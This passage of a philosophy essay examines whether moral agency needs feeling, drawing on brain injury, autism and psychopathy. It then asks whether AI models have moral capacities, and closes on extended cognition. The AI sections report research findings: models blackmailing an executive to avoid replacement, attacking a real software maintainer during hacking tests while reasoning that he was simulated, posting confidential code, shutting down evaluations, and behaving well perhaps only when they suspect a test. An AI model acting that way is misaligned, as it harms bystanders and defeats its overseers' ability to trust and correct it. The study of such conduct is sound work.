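Brain injuries offer a more direct test, since doctors can often say where the damage is and when it happened. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps link emotions to decisions. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) compared six adults who had damage to both sides of this region with twelve people who had other brain injuries and twelve who had none. The six patients had normal intelligence but showed little guilt, embarrassment or empathy, and their bodies reacted weakly to emotional pictures.

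All the participants considered 50 imaginary situations. In one, people are hiding from enemies who will kill them all if they hear a baby cry, and the only way to keep the baby quiet is to smother it. The six patients were more likely than the others to approve of harming one person in such cases. But they answered like everyone else when the harm had no such justification, for example when a parent abandoned a baby to avoid caring for it.

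The patients could therefore still recognise harm as a reason against an act. Their injury seems to have changed how they weighed a distressing act against its benefits. As with psychopathy, it is disputed whether the change made their judgements worse.

Such patients can find it harder to act on a judgement than to make one. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man known as EVR, who at the age of 35 had lost much of this region in an operation for a brain tumour. He had been a successful accountant with a family. After the operation he went bankrupt, lost several jobs and divorced twice, yet he did well on tests of intelligence and moral reasoning. He could also spend hours deciding where to eat, so his difficulty was not specifically moral.

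Injuries in early childhood seem to do more damage to moral reasoning itself. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. Both grew up in stable homes but lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned about moral problems as younger children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment.

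Two people are too few to support a general conclusion, but a larger comparison by Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues in 2014 had similar results. Patients with ventromedial injuries from childhood or adolescence were more likely than other people to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. Patients who suffered similar injuries as adults rejected such acts as often as healthy people did.

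An early brain injury may impair more than feeling. The damaged region also helps people learn from rewards and punishments, so an injured child may not learn from being told off. Parents and teachers may also treat a difficult child differently, and by adulthood it is hard to separate the effects of this from those of the injury.

Sackris mentions a more extreme case of adult injury, in which a man's limbic system, a group of brain structures important for emotion, was destroyed but his conception of morality did not change. He became ill at 28, after he had learned what other people care about. Later tests showed that he could still feel pain, so his case does not show that someone could keep a conception of morality without any feeling.

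### Autism and two kinds of empathy

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue in 2002 that moral agency does not require empathy. She believed that autistic people lack empathy, but pointed out that many of them think carefully about what is right and try hard to do it. Moral agency, on her view, requires a concern to act for good reasons, an idea that owes much to Immanuel Kant. Psychopaths lack this concern, and they often neglect their own long-term interests as well as other people's. A lack of sympathy for others would not explain why they neglect their own interests.

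Elisa Aaltola replied in 2014 by distinguishing two kinds of empathy. According to Semler, Aaltola uses "cognitive empathy" for representing what another person feels and "affective empathy" for sharing the feeling. On this account, autistic people have difficulty with cognitive empathy but plenty of affective empathy, while psychopaths have the reverse pattern. If autistic people are moral agents and psychopaths are not, moral agency seems to depend on affective empathy rather than cognitive empathy.

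Aaltola's argument depends on psychopaths lacking moral agency, but Semler notes that they may be moral agents who choose to do wrong. Psychopaths are also often impulsive and bad at planning, so even if they are not moral agents, a lack of affective empathy may not be the reason.

Current research conflicts with Kennett's starting point. In 2008 Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed photographs of people in emotional situations to adults with Asperger syndrome, which is now diagnosed as autism. These adults were worse than others at working out what the people in the photographs felt, but reported as much concern for them. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found that a weak brain response to another person's pain was linked to alexithymia, difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, and not to autism itself. Alexithymia is much more common among autistic people, but many of them do not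 have it.

These findings support Aaltola's distinction, but not the idea that all autistic people have the same pattern of empathy. Some reviews still find slightly lower average scores for affective empathy, and the results depend on the test. The difficulty with cognitive empathy may also be partly mutual. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, used the term "double empathy problem" to describe how autistic and non-autistic people find it hard to understand each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ. Later experiments have found that non-autistic people often misread autistic people's expressions.

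An autistic interviewer may therefore miss a sign that a witness is upset and be very sorry to learn of it afterwards. Such a person is a poor example of moral agency without empathy. Kennett may still be right that moral agency does not require empathy, but she would need better examples to show it. Aaltola's argument depends on a contrast between autistic people and psychopaths, so it is also weaker if Larsen and colleagues are right about psychopaths.

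### What a deficit could mean

Even a clear link between reduced feeling and poor moral judgement would have several possible explanations. Feeling might be part of the moral capacity itself, so nobody could have the capacity without it. People might need feeling to acquire the capacity but not to keep it. Or feeling might usually help people exercise a capacity that can also work without it. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when someone loses the feeling.

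| Role of feeling | Loss in adulthood | Loss in early childhood | Effect of other sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the capacity | The capacity disappears | The capacity never develops | They cannot restore it |
| Necessary for acquiring it | The capacity survives | The capacity never develops | They cannot replace feeling during childhood |
| The usual aid | Performance may get worse | Development may be slower or different | They can make up for the loss |

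The evidence from injuries on judging right and wrong fits the second row best. Koenigs's patients, who lost many of their emotional reactions as adults, kept much of their moral judgement, whereas people injured early in life seem not to have developed it normally. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* suggests a mechanism in which a child who hits another child finds the victim's distress unpleasant and comes to associate hitting with that feeling. A child who does not mind the distress will not learn this association in the usual way.

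EVR's case suggests that a different row may apply to acting on moral judgements. He could reason about what to do but could not run his life, so emotion may still play a part in turning judgements into decisions. A defender of the first row could go further and say that adults with such injuries remember the right answers but no longer see why they matter. This is hard to refute with written dilemmas alone, but the patients had to deal with unfamiliar situations, so they were not just repeating memorised answers.

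Sackris doubts that people have a single moral capacity that an injury could remove. Different moral problems seem to involve different parts of the brain, and people also use those parts for other decisions. Sackris therefore argues that someone's moral judgement could not be generally impaired while the rest of their reasoning was intact. But damage to a general ability can affect mostly one kind of decision. A person who was unmoved only by other people's distress would make most of their mistakes in moral matters, even if the brain had no special region for morality.

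To distinguish between the three explanations, researchers would need to give the same tests to people who suffered similar injuries at different ages, and check whether they could still learn from reward and punishment. Researchers could also use explanation and practice to try to teach children who react weakly to others' distress to treat it as a reason. If the children learn to do this and can apply it to new situations, then the usual feeling is not necessary even for acquiring the capacity. If they only learn to give the expected answers, that would support one of the explanations in the first two rows.

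In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve people with congenital insensitivity to pain, who had never felt physical pain. They recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else did, but tended to underestimate it when they saw an injury without any visible or audible reaction. Those with more emotional empathy made better estimates. This suggests that having felt pain helps people notice it in others, but that other information can partly replace that experience. But the participants may have used other feelings to make up for the one they lacked.

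### From human brains to other realisers

None of these studies could show by itself that a machine needs feeling. An injury shows which parts one system depends on, but other systems may do the same job without those parts. Cutting the fuel line stops a petrol car, but electric cars run without one. Even if every person who lost all emotion also lost the ability to treat distress as a reason, this might be only because human brains use emotion to give reasons their weight. To extend the result to machines, one would have to explain what feeling contributes and why nothing else could contribute it.

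In contrast, a single person who felt nothing at all but still recognised moral reasons and acted on them would refute the claim that feeling is always necessary. No such person is known. Psychopaths can be angry or bored, patients like Koenigs's still have some emotions, and people who cannot feel physical pain can be sad. Véliz requires only some experience of pleasure and pain, not a normal emotional life, so all these people may meet her condition.

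The measurements are also hard to interpret. Sweating, brain activity and questionnaire answers are signs of emotion, but emotion includes bodily reactions and effects on attention and learning as well as felt experience. In people these usually occur together. When an injury disrupts several of them at once, researchers cannot tell from the resulting deficit whether the person needed the experience or only its usual causes and effects. A functionalist could accept that a moral agent needs something that plays the same role as emotion and still deny that it has to feel anything.

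People under deep general anaesthesia may feel nothing and cannot weigh moral reasons, but this does not settle whether weighing moral reasons depends on feeling. They cannot do arithmetic either, and hardly anyone concludes from this that a calculator must have feelings to do it.

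## Whether AI systems have moral capacities or only reproduce their outputs

Suppose someone describes an interview to a large language model and asks whether the interviewer should continue when the witness's hands start to shake. Most current models will say the interviewer should pause, and give sensible reasons. This answer would be good evidence of moral capacities in a person, but it is weaker evidence in a model, because the human writing the model learned from contains many such answers, and it might have learned to produce them without the capacity that produces them in people.

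### The mimicry argument

In 2024 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober turned a doubt of this kind into an argument about consciousness. They compare talking machines with animal mimics. Monarch butterflies taste bad, so birds learn to avoid their orange and black wings. Viceroy butterflies evolved similar wings, and birds avoid them too. The wings are evidence that a monarch tastes bad but not that a viceroy does, because viceroys would have evolved them either way.

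Fluent conversation is normally a sign of a conscious speaker, but Schwitzgebel and Pober think that chatbots converse like us because developers train them to, whether or not they are conscious. They think the behaviour of extraterrestrials who had developed language and technology on another planet would be good evidence of consciousness, because the extraterrestrials would not have got these abilities by copying us.

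A version of the argument for moral capacities would go like this:

1. Good moral answers from a person are evidence of moral capacities, because those capacities usually explain the answers.
2. A model that learned from human moral talk would give similar answers whether or not it had the capacities.
3. The answers alone are therefore weak evidence that the model has them.

By this reasoning, if Semler's extraterrestrial TJ and a chatbot gave identical answers, TJ's would be better evidence of moral capacities, provided TJ had not learned the answers from humans.

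The second premise is doubtful when the questions are new. A pupil can copy the answers to yesterday's sums without understanding them, but she cannot keep getting new sums right unless she can do arithmetic. Perhaps a model likewise cannot keep predicting what thoughtful people would say about unfamiliar cases unless it has acquired something like their capacities. Children also learn much of their morality by imitation. A three-year-old often says sorry only because her father has told her to, and we don't conclude that she will never mean it. Schwitzgebel and Pober could reply that we have separate evidence about the child, who has a human brain and will probably grow up like other people.

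*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects to doubts like theirs by imagining a mimic that interacts with us exactly as a person does. It argues that anyone who still treats the mimic differently must be relying on a metaphysical commitment, since nothing in the interaction supports the difference. But ordinary evidence can also come from outside the interaction. Someone who knows how viceroy butterflies evolved their wing pattern has a historical reason to trust the pattern less, and the way developers trained a model is historical evidence of the same kind.

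The mimicry argument does not show that a mimic lacks what it seems to have. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, which taste bad to birds. In 1991 the biologists David Ritland and Lincoln Brower fed birds the butterflies' wingless bodies, and the birds disliked viceroys about as much as monarchs. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, allows that investigators might similarly find that the mechanisms behind an AI agent's mimicry are functionally equivalent to the neural mechanisms behind human behaviour.

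The argument is also weaker for moral capacities than for consciousness, because several moral capacities are largely abilities to do things, whereas a creature might behave perfectly and feel nothing. A system that reliably passed Hills's test of moral understanding, in cases unlike any in its training data, would be hard to dismiss as an imitation. The practical difficulty in testing these capacities is finding cases that differ enough from the training data.

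### Tests that an imitator should fail

In *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities called this difficulty the "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. They want tests of moral competence as well as moral performance. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes performance as giving acceptable answers and competence as being able to give them for morally appropriate reasons.

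*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it on a particular occasion. A tourist can read a flawless sentence from a phrasebook without knowing the language, and a native speaker who knows it perfectly can make mistakes when she is tired.

Haas and colleagues see further obstacles to measuring competence. Moral decisions usually depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, so a correct answer does not show which ones produced it. For example, an interviewer may stop an interview because the witness is upset or because the room is cold. People also disagree about morality, so a model with users all over the world should not be judged by whether it agrees with one group of them.

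They recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. An adversarial test presents a case in which an imitator is likely to go wrong. One of their examples is a man who donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. A model that reacted to superficial similarities might object that this is incest, which it is not, though the case raises other moral questions. A comparable test for the AI interviewer would be a witness who wants to continue and has explained that her hands shake because she has Parkinson's disease. In a confirmatory test, testers look for positive evidence of competence. If they changed only the witness's explanation and the model changed its advice accordingly, this would suggest that the model was responding to the right fact.

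No single test of this kind is conclusive. Passing the Parkinson's case shows that the model doesn't rely on trembling hands alone, but it may rely on some other shortcut. Once researchers publish a test, later models may learn its answers.

The tests also have a practical purpose. UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example of relying on a model to decide who receives an organ transplant. Someone who has only seen the model do well on familiar cases has little idea what it will do with an unusual patient. Haas and colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale.

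### Judgement

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns what models say about moral problems. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in a *New York Times Magazine* column. Nine hundred Americans rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas and, on average, found the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* says that models appear to give reasonable answers although they lack emotion and self-consciousness.

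The ratings show that GPT-4o could produce explanations that people found convincing, which is close to one of the abilities in Hills's test. They don't show that the considerations in an explanation produced the advice. A fluent writer can justify a conclusion she reached by tossing a coin. Readers may also have rated the explanations higher because their style was clear and sympathetic.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) tested whether models give the same advice when the wording changes. They gave realistic dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and to samples of 285, 474 and 491 people. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. But they also preferred inaction more strongly, and most of them were biased towards answering "no", which people were not. Such a model might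 answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet about him.

This counts directly against regulative control, because the reasons for reporting the colleague are the same under both wordings. But Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so the biases are probably not an inevitable result of learning from text. The study tested models from 2024, which developers have since replaced.

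Dilemmas of this kind also usually state every morally relevant fact, which leaves little to notice. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises existing evaluations for focusing on whether a model's verdicts match people's. In related work from 2025, Kilov and colleagues scored how well six models identified the relevant features of a case, weighed them and combined them into a judgement. They compared the models with professional philosophers and with people untrained in ethics. The models generally did better than the untrained people on standard cases, but several did significantly worse when the researchers buried the important facts among irrelevant details. The man with the glasses is similar, since he can weigh a witness's distress but may not notice it.

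*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) measured sensitivity more narrowly, by asking models to find moral content in Reddit comments that human annotators had already labelled. Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 26 per cent of the comments labelled "care", which covers concern about suffering and harm, while BERT, a much smaller kind of language model from 2018, missed about 16 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed only 2 per cent of the comments with any moral content, but it also found moral content in 79 per cent of the comments that had none.

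Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators. BERT's good result also shows that the task requires little. BERT cannot weigh considerations or explain its answers, so at best it does the job of the software in the glasses.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* judges that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and that they seem to have the moral perception earlier systems lacked. It invites doubters to put a moral problem to one of the best models. That is a fair test of whether the answers are good, but the mimicry argument discounts good answers as evidence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* is less favourable, concluding that AI agents lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. It proposes to measure competence by structural conditions instead of by comparison with people. According to MINT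 Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, such disagreements are common because each benchmark defines moral competence in its own way.

These results are evidence that current models have the more intellectual capacities on Himma's and Semler's lists. The models can apply moral concepts to new cases, state principles and explain how a principle applies. The evidence that they notice what nobody has pointed out is more mixed, and their answers to dilemmas show almost nothing about motivation, because the model doesn't have to act.

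### Mechanism

Ritland and Brower answered their question by testing the butterflies' bodies without the wings. Interpretability researchers similarly try to study what goes on inside AI models. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a particular direction in the space these numbers define. Researchers can find that direction by comparing the model's numbers for texts that involve the concept with its numbers for texts that do not. They can then strengthen or weaken the concept while the model is running, a technique called steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

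The second step is essential because a pattern that merely accompanies moral talk might have no effect, and because Chalmers's account of implementation requires a system's parts to affect one another as the organisation specifies.

Chenxiao Yu and colleagues (2026) applied both steps to moral concepts in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into "foundations" such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models represented the foundations separately, in a way that matched human judgements, and steering along the corresponding directions changed their answers predictably. So the models' moral answers depend partly on internal states that represent moral concerns, unlike replies from a memorised list. This is good evidence that the models have moral concepts, but it leaves open whether they care about anything those concepts apply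 to, since an actor also needs an idea of kindness to play a kind man.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026. Its researchers chose 171 words for emotions, had the model write stories about characters who felt them, and recorded the pattern of activity that went with each word. The patterns also appeared in ordinary conversations. When a user said they had taken a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" was stronger when the dose was more dangerous. This response is at least something like registering that a person is at risk.

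Steering showed that the patterns also influence the model's behaviour. In a fictional scenario, an early version of the model learned that a company planned to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. This rate rose when the pattern for "desperate" was strengthened and fell when the pattern for "calm" was.

These findings give functionalists some support for the idea that something in a machine can play the role of emotion, since the patterns have some of the usual causes and effects of emotions. The researchers do not conclude that the model feels anything. The patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text at hand, which may belong to a character in a story, so they are not simply the model's own lasting moods. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the model responds to reasons,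 because the desperation pattern pushed it towards blackmail without giving it a moral reason for blackmail.

Interpretability results are easy to overstate when researchers don't also use steering, which means altering a model's internal patterns to see how its behavior changes. *Section 4a*, an online summary of an Anthropic safety assessment, describes an AI model that posted confidential code publicly and shut down other people's evaluations. Patterns associated with concealment and manipulation were active during these episodes, and the summary infers that the model was aware of deceiving people. But a pattern for concealment might also be active while a model reads a spy novel. The activity shows that the model was processing the idea of concealment, not that it knew it was deceiving someone.

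### Conduct

The most detailed study of how models behave began with an accident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access enabled. Mythos 5 targeted a real software project unrelated to the exercise, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

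Like many current models, Mythos 5 writes out its reasoning before it acts. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes passages in which the model first ruled out one approach because real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later in the same run, it noted that the consequences were real but continued the attack.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. AI agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

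With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Its behavior did not change, and with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Mythos 5 was the worst case but not the only one. Of the seven models in this comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and conduct in just three models.

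In Semler's terms, Mythos 5 could identify the morally relevant fact, at least when asked. It is less clear whether it treated that fact as a reason when deliberating. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 plainly lacked regulative control in this setting, because its decision stayed the same as the reasons against it accumulated.

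When Mythos 5 did consider the maintainer, it often concluded that he or she was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for this conclusion. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In one argument, models started from the correct moral belief that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, and inferred that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. An AI interviewer that reasoned this way might decide that a sobbing witness was an actor, on the assumption that nobody would let it upset a real one.

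All the invalid arguments favoured continuing, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues speak of "motivated reasoning". Anthropic had reached a similar view in September after assessing four other incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while claiming in its written reasoning that the internet was simulated. When the researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Mythos 5 could evidently judge the evidence well, but did so less reliably when the right answer would have meant giving up the task.

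Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such conduct is. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, its main stated reason.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
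| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but Opus 5.5 gave the right kind of reason for holding back, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. GPT-5.5's record resembles that of an interviewer who spares a witness only because he always stops after ten minutes.

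The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. Kumari reports a similar contrast in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. But the rates vary a great deal with the scenario. When Anthropic rebuilt an exercise with no permitted solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful action in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

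The reason the newer models behave better is also uncertain. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. If they held back because they suspected a test, they resemble an interviewer who is considerate only when her supervisor is watching. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person.

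All these experiments used hacking exercises, which instruct a model to attack something. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports a different test, in which none of four models was confirmed to have sabotaged safety research. But similar misconduct has occurred outside tests. In a post on its alignment research, Anthropic mentions an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

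### A missing capacity or an unused one

People also fail to act on what they know. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to give a talk in another building, and each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Some were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped. Hardly anyone would conclude that the students who hurried past were incapable of treating suffering as a reason to help, since many of them would presumably have stopped on another day.

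Mythos 5 was in the middle of a task too, and its conduct may have been a similar lapse. An explicit order stopped most of its attacks, and in the software library incident it stopped attacking once the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised during a test that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

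John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza would count such reactions in a model's favour. They hold that if an agent's way of deciding would react to even one sufficient reason to act differently, it can react to any such reason. Alfred Mele objects with the case of a man with agoraphobia who has not left his house for ten years and would leave only if it caught fire. His reaction to a fire hardly shows that he could go out for a family wedding.

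Mythos 5 may respond to an order as this man responds to a fire. Sixteen statements about a real person did not change its behavior, but one instruction usually did, which suggests that it was responding to instructions and not to the harm. Researchers could check this with a test like the one Blair gave to men with psychopathy. In one exercise, the rules would permit an action that hurts a bystander, and in another they would forbid a harmless action. A model that held back only in the second exercise would be following rules.

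Asking Mythos 5 about harm may also have given it a cue that it lacked during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues asked their questions in separate replays, so the answers show what the model can judge when somebody raises the matter. If a reminder to consider bystanders before each step stopped the attacks, Mythos 5 would seem to have the capacity but need a prompt to use it. Needing the reminder every time would still be a deficiency, because part of moral sensitivity is noticing that there is a moral question. Inattention also cannot explain the run in which Mythos 5 recognised that the consequences were real and continued.

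That run looks more like a failure of motivation. Semler expects desires to motivate an agent, and whatever corresponds to a desire in Mythos 5 seems to have favoured finishing the task. She could say that Mythos 5 recognised a reason and acted against it, as weak-willed people do. McDowell would reject this description because he thinks anyone who properly sees another person's distress is already moved by it. On his view, Mythos 5's correct answers about harm are more like the tourist's phrasebook sentence.

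Further training might provide evidence that the replays cannot. Anthropic found that giving a model more exercises in good conduct during training reduced its biased reasoning. If such training made a model stop attacking but did not change its answers about harm, the model must already have had the moral knowledge and lacked the motivation or control to act on it. Researchers would have to measure the improvement in situations the model did not think were tests.

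## Where a person's capacity ends and the device begins

Unlike Mythos 5, the man with the glasses has the motivation to stop and lacks only the ability to see distress. Critics of extended cognition think the glasses are a tool he uses to see distress, not part of his moral capacity.

### Being connected to a process and being part of it

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is concluding that something is part of a person's thinking because it is closely connected to that thinking. A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing chemicals, but the nerve is not part of the muscle, and releasing the chemicals is not part of the contraction. Similarly, the glasses could reliably cause the man to notice distress without being part of his noticing.

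Defenders of extended cognition reply that a part need not have the properties of the whole. Wilson and Clark (2005), in *How to Situate Cognition*, borrow an example from Chalmers: a leader is a leader because of her followers, but the followers are not leaders. Similarly, the glasses could be part of the man's noticing without noticing anything themselves. This answers the joke about the pencil but not the case of the nerve and the muscle, because defenders still have to explain why the glasses are part of the process at all.

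Adams and Aizawa think that only a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process cognitive, could supply the explanation. They propose that cognitive processes must involve non-derived content, which is content that does not come from convention. A flashing red light means that an engine is overheating because people have agreed that it does, but a thought about a tree is about a tree without any such agreement. They also think that cognitive processes follow distinctive causal principles, such as the laws of human memory. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they call their position "contingent intracranialism", the view that cognition could extend into tools but in fact does not.

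The word "upset" on the display of the glasses has derived content, like the entries in Otto's notebook. The software is harder to classify. Adams and Aizawa argue that conventions cannot give brain states their meaning, because people cannot pick out a particular brain state and agree on what it should mean. But engineers do not usually assign meanings to the internal states of a neural network either. They choose the labels for its outputs, and researchers then have to discover what the internal states represent.

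One could object that a network's internal states get their meaning from the human labels it learned from. Adams and Aizawa themselves provide an answer when they discuss a mental image of two overlapping circles that stand for two sets with members in common. Nobody would have such an image if mathematicians had not invented the convention, but Adams and Aizawa think the convention explains only how the image arose, not what gives it meaning. The same could be true of the network's internal states and the labels.

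Their evidence about causal principles is also out of date. They pointed out that brains could recognise faces in varied conditions and process language, while consumer electronics could not. Ordinary phones now do both. Phones may still work on different principles from brains, but these abilities are no longer evidence of that.

Wilson and Clark reply more generally that even if every cognitive system must have some non-derived content, not every part of the system must have it. The man's brain could supply that content while the glasses did other work. Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) also defends the extended mind against both of Adams and Aizawa's charges.

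The demand for a mark of the cognitive is still reasonable. Walter (2010), in *Cognitive extension*, argues that the parity principle cannot support extended cognition without one, because we would not know which processes to count as cognitive if they happened in a head. If we had a mark, we could apply it directly to the device and would not need the principle. Semler's account of reasons-responsiveness partly meets this demand in the case of moral capacities, since it specifies what noticing distress and weighing it have to achieve. But it does not specify which of the many things that contribute to noticing distress are part of the noticing.

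### Whether embedded cognition explains enough

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, the philosopher Robert Rupert (2004) accepts that people rely on their surroundings far more than psychologists used to think, and argues that embedded cognition can explain this. If embedded and extended cognition account for the same facts, he thinks we should prefer the embedded view because it requires fewer changes to common sense and to established science.

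In one of his arguments, Otto can always reach the operator at telephone directory enquiries, gets numbers easily and believes what he hears. By the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, he would already know every listed number, which is absurd. Their fourth condition, that Otto must have consciously accepted the information in the past, avoids this result. But conscious acceptance happens inside Otto. If it determines what counts as his belief, the boundary of the organism matters after all, and it seems more natural to call the notebook a tool.

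Clark later holds that cognition is centred on the organism but not confined to it, so he can give the man's own judgement a special role and still count the glasses as part of the process.

Rupert's other main argument draws on research into memory. In one kind of experiment, people learn a list of married couples, then hear that everyone on it has divorced and remarried, and have to learn the new couples. They learn the second list more slowly than the first because the old pairs interfere. Someone who wrote both lists in a notebook would not have this trouble. People also remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up a sentence linking them than if they read somebody else's. A notebook entry is equally easy to look up whoever made up the sentence. Rupert concludes that memories and notes are different kinds of thing, and that a category broad enough to include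 both would explain very little.

Wilson and Clark answer that extended cognition never required the inner and outer parts to be alike, because applying the parity principle means ignoring where a process happens. External aids are often useful because they work differently from the processes in the head. Glasses that misread faces the way the man does would not help him.

This is a good reply to the evidence from memory, but if the glasses need not resemble anything in a brain, their similarity to a brain region cannot be what makes them part of the man's noticing. Wilson and Clark suggest that the interaction matters instead. When someone works out a problem with pen, paper and a graphics program, the person and the tools affect one another in such complicated ways that we may be unable to understand the whole by studying each part separately and adding up the results. The glasses are a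 poor example of this. They send the man a signal, and anyone who knew how accurate the software was and how much he trusted it could predict most of what he would notice.

Rupert also worries that psychologists would lose track of whom they are studying. Someone who wants to know how Sally develops between the ages of two and six has to follow Sally, not Sally with a ball one afternoon and Johnny with a book another. Wilson and Clark reserve the term "extended mind" for lasting and reliable combinations, which reduces the problem. Moral responsibility is another reason to keep track of the person, because if the man ignores a clear warning and his glasses break the next day, he still has to answer for ignoring it.

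The two sides also disagree about what experiments show. Wayne Gray and colleagues asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks that stayed hidden until they uncovered it. When the pattern took up to about three seconds longer to appear, people looked at it less often and memorised more of it. Gray's team concluded that people use whichever source takes less time, whether it is in the head or on the screen. Clark took this as support for extended cognition, which Rupert contests in *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems*. The finding seems compatible with both views, since using something because it is faster does not make it part of the person, just as taking the bus when it is faster than walking does not make the bus part of a commuter's body.

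In *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, Clark insists that the embedded view could obscure much of value. That may be true of a mathematician working with her diagrams, but Rupert's description of the man with the glasses seems to leave out little that a psychologist would want to know.

### Testing the boundary by experiment

Some philosophers have tried to settle the matter without a mark of the cognitive by asking what makes anything a component of a mechanism. The philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposed an answer in 2007. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on the Brains blog, states it as two conditions:

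1. the component is a part of the thing whose activity we want to explain;
2. changing what the component does changes the whole activity, and changing the whole activity changes what the component does.

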